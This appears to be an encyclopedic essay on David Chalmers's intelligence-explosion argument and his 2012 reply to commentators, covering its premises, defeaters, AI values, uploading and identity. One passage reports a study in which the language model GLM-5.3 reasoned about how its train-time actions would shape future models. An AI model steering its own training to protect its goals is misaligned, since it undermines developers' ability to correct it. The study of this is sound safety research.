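# Chalmers's "The Singularity: A Reply to Commentators" and his defense of the intelligence explosion argument

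## The 2010 argument for an intelligence explosion

*The Singularity: A Reply to Commentators* (2012) is an article by the philosopher of mind David Chalmers, published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* (volume 19, number 7, pages 141–167). It answers 26 commentaries on his longer paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), which appeared in the same journal (volume 17, numbers 9–10, pages 7–65). Both papers are about the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. Chalmers also calls this "the singularity", a word that other writers use more loosely for technological change that speeds up until nobody can predict its consequences.

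The exchange grew out of a talk. Chalmers gave one version at the Singularity Summit in New York in 2009 and another at a consciousness conference in Tucson in 2010. Uziel Awret, the symposium's guest editor, recalls in its *Introduction* (Awret 2012) that he and Chalmers agreed at a party after the Tucson conference that the talk would suit a special issue. Awret ended up with enough commentaries for two issues. Nine of the commentators were academic philosophers and eight were AI researchers, by Chalmers's count in the reply; the rest included an economist, a physicist, a neuroscientist and a psychiatrist. The symposium later became a book. Chalmers remarks on a web page listing his *papers on AI and computation* that the argument for an intelligence explosion "holds up pretty well".

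The reasoning goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities could design better machines than humans can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that such a machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers leaves out this condition when he quotes the passage, but Connolly, Althaus and Skipper restore it in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

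Chalmers wanted to turn this into an argument with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. Three labels do much of the work. *AI* is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. *AI+* is artificial intelligence beyond the most intelligent human. *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

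1. Absent defeaters, AI will exist before long.
2. If AI exists, then absent defeaters AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If AI+ exists, then absent defeaters AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" adds one "before long" and two "soon afters", which Chalmers treats as centuries, with perhaps an extra century of slack. He deliberately made these periods long. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems.

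### Reaching human level and passing it

Chalmers calls the first premise the equivalence premise and supports it mainly with an argument from brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense of a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, that people will before long be able to emulate it, and that an emulated brain would count as AI. He uses "emulation" as Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) do in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They borrowed the term from computer science. In their usage, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics the causal processes inside it. They suggest that engineers would not have to understand how a brain produces intelligence. A database of its low-level parts, together with the local rules by which its state changes from moment to moment, might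 be enough. They also warn that a computation can be possible in principle but not feasible.

Several objections to AI bear on this step. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus both denied that a computer program could match human thought. Chalmers points out that each still allowed the brain to be some other kind of mechanism, and the argument doesn't require AI to be an ordinary computer. If the brain relies on exotic quantum processes, engineers can try to use those too. John Searle and Ned Block argued that an emulation might behave just like a person without having a mind. Chalmers sets this aside by stipulating that "intelligence" refers only to behavior and dispositions to behave. A system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. Finally, something nonphysical might steer the brain and resist emulation. Chalmers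 sees little evidence for this but does not regard the question as closed.

Chalmers also argues from evolution. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. An opponent could reply that evolution needed extraordinary luck, or a history too complicated to repeat, and Chalmers claims only a prima facie case.

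The second premise, the extension premise, depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because people can't easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution (breeding programs through variation and selection) seem extendible, because people can nearly always improve the program, the learning algorithm or the selection process. If one of these methods produces AI, improving it further should produce AI+.

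Brain emulation is the main support for the equivalence premise, but Chalmers concedes that it is not obviously extendible. Past a certain point, a more faithful emulation of a brain is just a more faithful copy of the same intelligence. He proposes that emulated brains, running fast or in large clusters, or with deliberate modifications, would help to find a method that is extendible. This additional claim is plausible, but the emulation argument does not by itself establish it. An opponent could also hold that humans are already at a peak of possible intelligence, or that the human capacity to create intelligence happens to stop exactly at the human level. Chalmers notes both possibilities and finds neither very likely.

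### From one generation to the next

The third premise, the amplification premise, is Good's reasoning in a stricter form. Call the first AI+ AI(1), and call its creator, human or machine, AI(0). Let δ be the difference in intelligence between them, and count one system as *significantly* more intelligent than another only when the gap is at least δ. For each later generation, AI(n+1) is by definition a system that AI(n) creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AI(n). Then:

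- (i) If there is AI+, there is an AI(1).
- (ii) For every n greater than 0, if there is an AI(n), then absent defeaters there will be an AI(n+1).
- (iii) If there is an AI(n) for every n, there will be AI++.

The amplification premise follows by mathematical induction. Step (i) is true by definition. Step (iii) holds as long as the increases are enough to reach superintelligence, which Chalmers ensures by defining δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say a hundred times.

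The argument therefore depends almost entirely on step (ii), and specifically on the claim that if AI(n) is significantly more intelligent than AI(n−1), then AI(n) can create something significantly more intelligent than anything AI(n−1) can create. Since AI(n−1) can create AI(n), AI(n) can create something significantly more intelligent than itself. The claim assumes what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument. He supports it mostly by observing that small differences in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average human, seem to make large differences to what people design.

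If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence passes 100 times its starting level in the 49th generation. In an example that Chalmers raises, a gain of 10% leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, halving each time. Intelligence then reaches 1.18 times its starting level after three generations and never exceeds about 1.21, however many follow. Every system in this second series is more intelligent than its creator, as in Good's account, but there is no explosion. In Chalmers's terms, the series fails at step (ii), because a gain of 5% is less than a δ of 10%.

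Chalmers observes that the thesis need only hold for one class of systems, provided that people can create an AI+ in that class and that its members can go on creating others in it. It also need only hold for one value of δ and for a limited number of generations, perhaps a hundred. Over a hundred generations, any steady gain of about 4.7% or more would produce the hundredfold increase. These weaker conditions make the thesis much easier to believe, but they still require gains that hold steady over dozens of generations.

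Another difficulty is that percentage increases in intelligence mean something only relative to a measure. Chalmers admits that if the argument succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it, perhaps a logarithmic one. If a quantity grows by 10% per generation, its logarithm grows by the same fixed amount each time, which is an ever smaller percentage. Chalmers responds by allowing only measures that agree well enough with intuitive judgments of intelligence. But he does not supply such a measure, and intuition is little help in judging whether one superhuman system is 10% or 5% more intelligent than another.

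The induction also doesn't establish how long each step takes, so "soon after" needs separate support. Chalmers adds an ancillary premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain, which would make the later steps much quicker than the step from humans to AI+. In the example, forty-nine generations would take about 25 years at six months each, which is "within decades", but almost five centuries at ten years each. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related point in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He reads Chalmers as modeling exponential growth, and exponential growth can be slow. At 2% a year, intelligence would need almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold.

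Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a *speed explosion*, in which faster machines design still faster ones, an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose each doubling of processor speed takes two years of the designers' own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months, because the designers themselves run faster, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If each round also raises intelligence by 10%, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within those four years. Chalmers acknowledges that physical limits rule out infinite growth, but argues that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits. Either explosion could happen without the other, since on his definitions a system that merely runs faster has not become more intelligent.

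### Doing without a single measure of intelligence

Many researchers doubt that intelligence is one thing, or that a measure designed for humans would apply to machines. Chalmers therefore restates the argument in terms of particular abilities. The argument requires a capacity G that is *self-amplifying*, meaning that increases in G bring proportionate or greater increases in the ability to create systems with G. People must also be able to create systems with more G than they have. Finally, there must be a capacity H that people care about and that correlates with G, at least in that a large enough increase in G always produces some small increase in H. Programming ability might serve as G, and some kind of reasoning ability as H.

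In the formal version of the argument, G(x) is the amount of G that a system x has, and G′(x) is the highest value of G that x can give to a system it creates. G is self-amplifying, starting from humans, if G′ exceeds G for humans and if, among the systems descended from them, multiplying G by some factor always multiplies G′ by at least that factor. Suppose that humans create AI(1), which has δ times as much G as they have. Then AI(1) can create systems with at least δ times as much G as the best that humans can create, and so at least δ times as much as AI(1) itself. The same reasoning applies to every later generation. A hundredfold increase in G takes log 100 / log δ generations, which gives the figure of 49 when δ is 1.1. If a hundredfold increase in H required a thousandfold increase in G, 73 generations would be enough.

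This version makes clear that an explosion in one ability need not increase the others. Chalmers thinks the capacity to do science is more likely to rise with G than the capacity to be happy. He adds that G might correlate with the capacity to *create* happy systems even if it does not correlate with the capacity to be happy. The reformulation does not solve the problem of scale, however. Self-amplification is a claim about ratios, and we can rank programmers from worse to better without knowing what it would mean for one to be 1.1 times as good as another.

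### Obstacles and defeaters

On this analysis, an intelligence explosion requires a self-amplifying capacity, a correlation between that capacity and others that matter, and systems that use the capacities they have. Chalmers groups the possible obstacles to an explosion by which of these requirements they would block.

*Structural obstacles* are reasons why no capacity amplifies itself in the required way. Humans might already be near the upper limit of possible intelligence, or they might be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves. The structural obstacle Chalmers takes most seriously is that returns might diminish, as in the series that stalls at 1.21. *Correlation obstacles* arise if some capacity does explode but few others increase with it, so that machines become extraordinarily good at programming but remain no better than people at science or at making peace. *Manifestation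 obstacles*, which are the defeaters, arise if the capacities exist but nobody uses them.

The argument concludes that there will be superintelligence "absent defeaters". If anything that prevented a singularity counted as a defeater, this would only mean that superintelligence will come unless it does not. Chalmers avoids this problem by counting something as a defeater only if it stops systems from using a capacity they really have. The argument would therefore be refuted by a world with ample resources and no wars or disasters, in which everyone wants better AI and works hard at it, but progress still peters out a little above human level. That world would have no defeaters and no superintelligence. Structural obstacles to progress thus count against the premises and are not covered by the proviso.

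Chalmers assumes that a system with the capacity to do something will do it if it is sufficiently motivated and its circumstances are reasonably favorable, so defeaters are either *situational*, like a nuclear war, or *motivational*. But if AI+ systems could design their successors only with more energy or computing power than anyone can obtain, the shortage could be described either as an unfavorable circumstance or as a lack of capacity. Chalmers mentions this ambiguity in a footnote and says that it will not matter much for his purposes. It matters a good deal for testing the argument, because the shortage leaves the argument intact if it is an unfavorable circumstance but counts against it if it is a lack of capacity. In the 2012 reply, Chalmers lists resource limitations among the situational defeaters.

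Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely. People might lose the desire to build AI or AI+ as the prospect came closer, or governments might block the work by legal, financial or military means. AI+ systems might decline to create successors, either because they were designed that way or because they saw that successors would not serve their interests. A single AI+ that greatly valued creating still greater AI+ could overcome these obstacles if it came first, but if it came later, other AI+ systems might restrain it. Chalmers did not think it was obvious that any defeater would appear, and he doubted that prevention could work indefinitely. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power would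 create it first.

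## The 2012 reply on whether an explosion would happen

By Chalmers's count, about four of the 26 commentaries firmly predicted a singularity, and eleven or so leaned that way or at least discussed the idea sympathetically. Three, by the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Jesse Prinz and the economist Robin Hanson, were mildly skeptical, and seven rejected the idea outright. His lists omit Richard Brown's commentary, which is about consciousness. Chalmers thought that numbering his premises had only partly succeeded in getting the skeptics to address them. Of the seven firm skeptics, Selmer Bringsjord, Drew McDermott and Arkady Plotnitsky discussed the premises in detail. He complained that Igor Aleksander, Susan Greenfield, Francis Heylighen and Chris Nunn did not really engage with them.

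The complaint is a little unfair, because Awret easily matched some of these four to premises. He reads Greenfield as denying both that the brain is a machine and that people will be able to emulate it, and he thinks Heylighen seems to deny the same two claims.

### Understanding, bodies and complexity

The neuroscientist Greenfield, the cyberneticist Heylighen and the psychiatrist Nunn all held that intelligence is more than information processing. Greenfield feared that AI would lack understanding, Heylighen that it would lack a body in a real environment, and Nunn that it would lack a culture. Chalmers replies that he never equated intelligence with information processing, and that his argument still works if "understanding" replaces "intelligence" throughout. An emulated brain would understand as much as a person does, better methods would yield systems that understand more, and those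 systems would create others that understand more still.

This substitution matters because Greenfield, according to Awret, thinks that understanding depends on consciousness. In 2010 Chalmers set aside John Searle's doubts about machine minds by stipulating that intelligence is a matter of behavior. If Greenfield is right, that stipulation no longer helps, because whether an emulated brain understands anything depends on whether it is conscious. Chalmers could still appeal to behavior, but he would then be answering a different question from hers.

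Chalmers responds better to the objections about bodies and culture. If these are crucial, engineers can put the AI in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate the surroundings along with the brain, which would take more computing. Heylighen suggests that a lack of values might slow an explosion to a halt, as a shortage of resources would. His only reason is that values need a rich environment, so Chalmers gives him the same answer. But Chalmers does not mention that a robot has to wait for physical events, however fast its processor runs. An AI that needs real surroundings to learn from would therefore lose much of the speed that was supposed to make the later steps quick.

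Aleksander, an AI researcher, argued that existing AI was far from human level and that designing anything more intelligent than a person would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers answers that the distance counts against human-level AI within years or perhaps decades, but hardly against it within centuries. He responds to the point about self-knowledge by saying that engineers could copy a brain by brute force and study the copy later, and that machine learning or artificial evolution might reach intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one.

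Plotnitsky, a cultural theorist, thought the brain might be too complex to emulate. Chalmers replies with a rough timetable. He expects that by the end of this century people will be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well. He allows another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture, and a third century for the body and its environment. He admits that these are "seat-of-the-pants estimates", and they do not refute Plotnitsky. But Plotnitsky's worry, as Awret summarizes it, is that nobody can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, and Chalmers's argument requires only that an emulation reproduce a brain's approximate patterns of behavior.

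### Luck and the evolutionary argument

The most careful objection to the first premise came from Shulman and Bostrom (2012), who were sympathetic to the conclusion but questioned the argument from evolution. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* compares two possibilities. In one, simple nervous systems improve smoothly into human-level brains on most planets with life. In the other, intelligence takes such extraordinary luck that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of those planets. Either way, every civilization that exists will find that evolution produced it. We therefore seem unable to infer from our own existence how hard it was for intelligence to evolve.

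Whether it is no guide depends on an unsettled dispute about how people should reason from their own existence. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, observers should reason as if each were a random draw from all the observers in some class. Under the *self-indication assumption*, they should also favor hypotheses on which more observers exist. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. A woman learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. If she uses self-sampling alone, she starts at even odds. Everyone is in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails, so she should now think heads 100 times as likely as tails. If she adds self-indication, she starts out thinking tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people, and learning her room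 number brings her back to even odds.

For evolution, self-sampling does not answer the objection, since all evolved intelligent beings find themselves on planets where intelligence evolved. Self-indication favors easy evolution by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to outweigh contrary evidence of a trillion trillion to one. Chalmers writes that he is fairly sympathetic to "their" self-indication assumption, but Shulman and Bostrom present it as one of two leading theories and warn that drawing such strong empirical conclusions from almost no evidence may seem objectionable. Self-indication also has the strange implication that anyone who gives even the slightest chance to a world with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain of living in one.

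They therefore look for evidence that counts even under self-sampling. Observer selection guarantees only that intelligence evolved among the observers' own ancestors. Octopuses have memory, visual communication and tool use, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. So evolving a fairly capable brain from a primitive nervous system is probably not astronomically hard. Chalmers accepts this point. The octopus evidence doesn't show how hard it was to evolve nervous systems, which originated only once, or to get from the intelligence of octopuses and crows to that of humans.

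The timing of evolution is also evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. A step is "hard" if it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* such steps within a time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*. Earth has perhaps 1.1 billion of its 5.5 billion habitable years left, so humans evolved with a fifth of the time remaining. If intelligence required seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the planets where it evolved would have produced it this early, and the share shrinks with more steps. On this model, it is likely that fewer than eight steps were hard and that at most one of them occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged. The model limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was.

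Shulman and Bostrom also estimate the computing power needed for the most literal version of the plan, rerunning evolution on computers. Simulating the world's neurons over a billion years of evolution in one year of running time would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶. Computers had lately taken about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, so a century at that pace would barely reach the bottom of the range. Two centuries would cover all of it, which is within Chalmers's time frame, but it is hard to believe the pace would hold that long. Engineers could certainly search more efficiently than nature did, but nobody can say whether that would reduce the requirement by five orders of magnitude or twenty-five.

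Chalmers concluded that the evolutionary argument was worth taking seriously, but that worries about complexity and selection made it best to treat it as secondary to the argument from brain emulation. He says that one sound argument for a premise is enough. But emulation was the route to AI that was not obviously extendible, so relying on it more for the first premise leaves more work to do in defending the second.

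### Bringsjord on classes of computation

Bringsjord's objection comes from the theory of computation. A Turing-level system can compute whatever an ordinary digital computer could, given unlimited time and memory. A super-Turing system, if there are any, could also solve problems that no such computer can, like deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop. Bringsjord mainly argues that Turing-level systems can never create super-Turing ones, so no series of machines starting from ordinary AI can reach AI++. He adds that humans are super-Turing, in which case ordinary AI can't even match them.

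Chalmers gives two answers to Bringsjord's main argument. First, intelligence in the ordinary sense is not a matter of computational class. If humans are Turing-level, then mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same class, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that Einstein is near the top of it. Second, the theorem covers only a machine that works with its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. A machine that could manipulate noncomputable processes in nature might use them to assemble a super-Turing system.

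Chalmers points out that Bringsjord offers no argument in his commentary for the claim about humans. Elsewhere Bringsjord has relied on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but Chalmers thinks such arguments fail. And if human brains use noncomputable processes, engineers could presumably use them too.

The answer about Einstein is enough to defeat the main argument, but the one about engineers is weaker. If brains did work that way, nobody could emulate them on ordinary computers, and Chalmers had just made emulation the chief support for his first premise. He would have to replace it with a technology that no one has begun to describe, and his estimate of three centuries would have little basis.

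### McDermott on shrinking gains

The AI researcher McDermott objects to the step from AI+ to AI++. He calls the argument unsound because a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, reaches a limit. Chalmers replies that McDermott overlooked the definition of a generation, which requires a gain of at least δ.

Chalmers is right about the logic, but this doesn't help him much, because shrinking gains would end the series. McDermott needed to say that at some point no system will be able to create a successor that improves on it by the required amount. Chalmers grants that one can question the argument there, and says only that the formal point gives no reason to.

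McDermott also objected that no method of producing AI is extendible without limit. According to Awret, he argued against direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution, and held that hardware breakthroughs come in unpredictable jumps. Chalmers replies that only the second premise relies on extendible methods, and that a small, finite extension is enough there. His reply removes the need for unlimited extension, but it doesn't address the doubt about whether today's methods would extend even a little way past human level.

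In a separate report, McDermott (2012) claimed that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, and most computer scientists believe it is false. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute, agreed that it is probably false but argued that this is irrelevant to whether an intelligence explosion can happen. McDermott's formal definition required each improved program to solve, in a feasible time, all the problems of a steadily growing size in one of the hardest classes of such problems. An intelligence explosion requires only programs that improve until they vastly outperform humans, who cannot solve all those problems either. Muehlhauser reported that McDermott accepted the rebuttal.

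Even if no single method leads all the way from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods. He contrasts *hill-climbing*, in which a designer makes small improvements until none of them helps any more, with "hill-leaping", in which a designer sees that a quite different design would be better and goes straight to it. Evolution mostly climbs, and Shulman and Bostrom likewise expect human engineers to notice and bypass dead ends where natural selection would get stuck. This is a good reason to doubt that progress will stop at the first peak, but it gives no reason to expect every leap to be as large as the last, which the argument requires.

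Chalmers admits that he has no conclusive argument that AI++ is possible. McDermott had conceded that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilization were also the maximum possible. Chalmers thinks it would be just as surprising if that minimum were anywhere near the maximum, because the space of possible computations is vast and evolution has sampled little of it.

Chalmers also has a fallback argument that even if humans are close to the best possible algorithms, speed and numbers might almost suffice. He imagines a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. He suggests that such a being would stand to people as people stand to dogs, if not to mice. It would be working about 158 million times as fast as the whole project. But much of the project's time went into building plants to make uranium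 and plutonium, and thinking faster would not have built the plants in a second. The fallback also gives up the idea of an intelligence explosion, since Chalmers claims only "something quite close to a singularity". He agrees with another commentator, Marcus Hutter, that the line between a gain in speed and a gain in intelligence is hard to draw.

Chalmers also criticized weak arguments on his own side. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that the laws of physics require the universe to collapse, and that only artificial intelligence could survive and steer the collapse. Chalmers doubted the physics and replied that human-level AI might be enough to steer it. Jürgen Schmidhuber claimed that his Gödel machines, programs designed to rewrite themselves once they can prove that a change is an improvement, were well on the way to an explosion. Chalmers noted that their implementation lagged far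 behind the theory.

### Doom and significance

Prinz argued that something would stop an explosion. He started from Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, on which most beings with experiences like ours are simulated if advanced civilizations run many simulations of people. Prinz reasoned that if a singularity is likely, it has probably happened already, and superintelligent beings are simulating us. He thought they would probably destroy us before we create an AI++ that could threaten them.

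Chalmers has some sympathy for Bostrom's argument but doubts the last step. He thinks superintelligent scientists would probably run millions of simulations at once and gather the statistics at the end, as people do when they leave a program running overnight. An unobserved simulation poses little danger to those who run it, so they would have little reason to end it early. This is a guess about how such beings would behave, but so is Prinz's prediction. Prinz also mentioned disease, weapons and environmental ruin, and Chalmers replies by repeating that he claimed only that there will be a singularity absent defeaters. This is consistent, but it means that Prinz could be right about everything that will actually happen without contradicting Chalmers.

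Hanson objected that the conclusion is too weak to be interesting, because existing trends will lead to AI++ anyway. IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect), and culture and the economy add to what people can do collectively. Chalmers replies that these trends won't produce AI++ in time. At three points a decade, IQ scores would rise 90 points in 300 years, which is AI+ at best. Economic and cultural growth may be more powerful, but by Hanson's own account it took about 100,000 years to raise humanity's collective abilities by as much as the gap between a mouse and a human. Chalmers says Hanson gives no argument for expecting another such increase within centuries.

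Hanson did give an argument about timing, though it is thin. The human population doubled about every 100,000 years among foragers and every thousand years among farmers, and the industrial economy doubles about every fifteen years. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to two or three months, and Hanson thought it might come within a century or so. He was extrapolating from two earlier jumps in the growth of population and output, not intelligence. But Chalmers's own induction leaves the timing open, so he is in a weak position to base his answer to Hanson on timing.

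Dennett's one concrete objection was that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be too human-centered to measure intelligence itself. Chalmers replies that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about, so an explosion in it would matter enormously. Dennett thought dependence on the Internet was more urgent to discuss, and McDermott thought the same of environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war. Chalmers answers that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, while thousands could still think about the Internet and millions about the environment.

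### The superteacher

One of the most interesting responses Chalmers had received came from a teacher in the audience at a talk in Berkeley, who noted that what is true of designing machines may also be true of teaching people. Chalmers turned the remark into a parody of I. J. Good's argument. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher at all the activities of teaching. Training teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could train even better teachers. There would then "unquestionably be a 'teaching explosion'", which would leave present-day education far behind.

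Nobody expects this to happen, and Chalmers suggests two reasons. It is far from clear that simply extending ordinary teacher training would produce a superteacher. And if one teacher is 10% better than another, her pupils won't necessarily be 10% better at teaching than the other's. Even if they were at first, the limits of the human brain might bring diminishing returns. A defender of the intelligence explosion can reply that teachers have to work with the brains their pupils already have, while a designer of AI can also change the hardware and architecture. That removes one cause of diminishing returns but doesn't rule out others, such as improvements getting harder to find as the easy ones run out.

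The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone cannot make an explosion credible. If the two differ, it must be because the proportionality thesis holds for AI design but not for teaching. Chalmers found it "a mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had focused on this thesis or on the structure of the space of possible minds. Aleksander came close, since by Awret's account he argued that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the capacity to design. Chalmers answered Aleksander on the state of AI and on self-knowledge, but did not address diminishing returns.

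## The 2012 reply on AI values, uploading and personal identity

If an intelligence explosion happens, its outcome for people will depend on the new systems' values and on whether people can join them. Chalmers devoted more than half of his 2010 paper to these questions, and the commentators pressed him much harder on the second.

### What successor systems will want

Chalmers uses "values" broadly to cover an AI system's goals, desires and preferences. In 2010 he argued that the first systems' values matter because they are likely to shape the values of every later generation. A system that values scientific progress, for example, has a reason to build successors that value it too. Once AI++ exists, its values may largely determine what happens in the world. Chalmers thought that if it valued science but was merely indifferent to human existence, people could not expect to survive in the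 long run.

How much control people have over those first values depends on how they build the systems. An emulated brain would start with roughly the values of its human original, including the bad ones, though these are at least familiar. Programmers who write an AI directly might be able to set its goals. With machine learning or artificial evolution, they can only reward or select for certain behavior and hope that it reflects suitable values. Deciding which values to aim for is also hard. An AI that wants people's values to be fulfilled might change the people to make them easier to satisfy, and one that wants the same things as people might compete with them for those things.

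Good values could also disappear between one generation and the next. An AI+ might have to build a powerful successor to save the world, with no time to get the successor's values right. It might also make a mistake in trying to pass on its values. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed building systems that people could prove would stay benign, along with all their descendants. Chalmers considered this an ideal and thought it optimistic to expect the first AI to meet it. He also suggested making early systems strongly averse to creating successors, so that people could study each generation before allowing the next. In his argument's terms, this aversion would be a deliberate and temporary motivational defeater.

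Chalmers was mostly thinking of systems that design their successors, but a model in training might influence later versions through its behavior. Højmark and Newman of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, describe an example in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026). While reading transcripts of standard tests, they noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions would shape future models. It sometimes reasoned that training might reinforce a misaligned action and make similar actions more likely later, and it factored this into its decisions. The model seemed to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers intended, but Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could protect them in the same way. A system that reasons like this is no longer just a passive object of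 its designers' efforts to set its values, though its reasoning doesn't show that it can influence later models.

Most of this assumes that a system of any level of intelligence can have any values, a view Chalmers associates with David Hume. Immanuel Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, an intelligence explosion would also produce a "morality explosion." Superintelligent systems might then reject the values people gave them and adopt better ones. Chalmers leans toward Hume but isn't certain. He defines intelligence by behavior alone, which makes the Kantian hope harder to sustain, because a system could be very good at getting results without being rational in Kant's demanding sense. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports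 a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 31% favored a Humean view of practical reason and 19% a Kantian one. The largest group, 39%, favored an Aristotelian view, which the contrast between Hume and Kant leaves out.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested an "AI Nanny", an AI+ that would detect and stop attempts to build further AI+ until people understood the risks better. Chalmers answers that a nanny would be much harder to build than an ordinary system of the same intelligence, so by the time one existed, a more intelligent unrestricted system would probably exist too and make it obsolete. A worldwide project with far more resources than any rival might avoid this, but he doubts that such coordination is feasible. A single breakaway group could leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried.

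This is a good reason to expect a nanny to arrive late, but it assumes that being one level ahead is enough to escape control. In 2010 Chalmers accepted that existing AI+ systems might restrain a newcomer determined to create successors. A nanny that controlled most of the world's computers might do the same to a slightly more intelligent rival.

Hanson compared the conflict between humans and machines to the conflict between generations, in which the old want to keep their power as the young gain it. Societies handle this with law and contracts, and he thought they could do the same with machines, with the older generation paying the younger to preserve certain loyalties. Chalmers objects that AI+ systems would be far more powerful relative to humans than the young are relative to the old. People might have too little to offer them, and the systems might have little incentive to respect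 human law. He points to what has tended to happen when invading societies met indigenous ones. Even if AI systems needed law to deal with each other, that law would not have to protect people. Hanson's proposal therefore seems to depend on the systems' values.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy analyzed how to confine an AI system in its early stages, and Chalmers had little to add.

### Whether an upload would be conscious

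In a world with superintelligent systems, Chalmers would like people to become superintelligent too. He thinks that to keep up, they will probably have to leave their biological brains behind by uploading. Greenfield doubts that uploading is practical, because neurons keep adapting to new situations. Chalmers replies that a simulation can include the chemistry by which neurons adapt, and that the extra detail is a difference of degree. Anyone considering uploading would still want to know whether the upload will be conscious and whether it will be the same person.

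Chalmers bases his case that an upload will be conscious on gradual replacement. Suppose engineers replace a woman's neurons one at a time with computational parts that have exactly the same inputs and outputs. Her behavior never changes, so at every stage she insists that she is as conscious as ever. If the final system is not conscious, her experience must either vanish suddenly or fade away. A sudden loss is hard to believe, because each step replaces only one tiny part. If her experience fades, then at some stage she sees only in black and white, say, but sincerely reports the usual colors. Chalmers finds it implausible that a conscious being whose mind works normally could be so wrong about her own experience. He concludes that she most likely stays fully conscious throughout.

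The woman's reports are not evidence for this conclusion, since the new parts would produce the same reports whether or not she was conscious. The argument depends on the claim that nobody could be so badly mistaken, and a philosopher who thinks consciousness requires biology can deny that claim. Chalmers accepts that fading is logically possible.

Dennett liked this argument and wondered why it had not led Chalmers to give up the view he is best known for, that there is a gap between physical processes and consciousness. On that view, somebody could know every physical fact about a brain and still not know what its experiences are like. Chalmers answers that the argument shows only that if a brain is conscious, so is a computer with the same organization. It doesn't explain why either is conscious. People should therefore see as large a gap for the computer as they do for the brain, if they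 see one at all. This answer seems right, and it also explains how Kurzweil, who wrote one of the commentaries, can believe both in conscious machines and in the gap.

### Two arguments about survival

A conscious upload might still be somebody else. In 2010 Chalmers gave one argument for thinking so and another for thinking the opposite.

In the first, a computer receives a copy of Dave's brain and the original survives, leaving two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It is natural to think that BioDave is Dave and keeps his possessions and friends, while DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is not Dave when the original survives, it is hard to see how destroying the original could make him Dave. Destructive uploading would then kill Dave and leave a digital twin.

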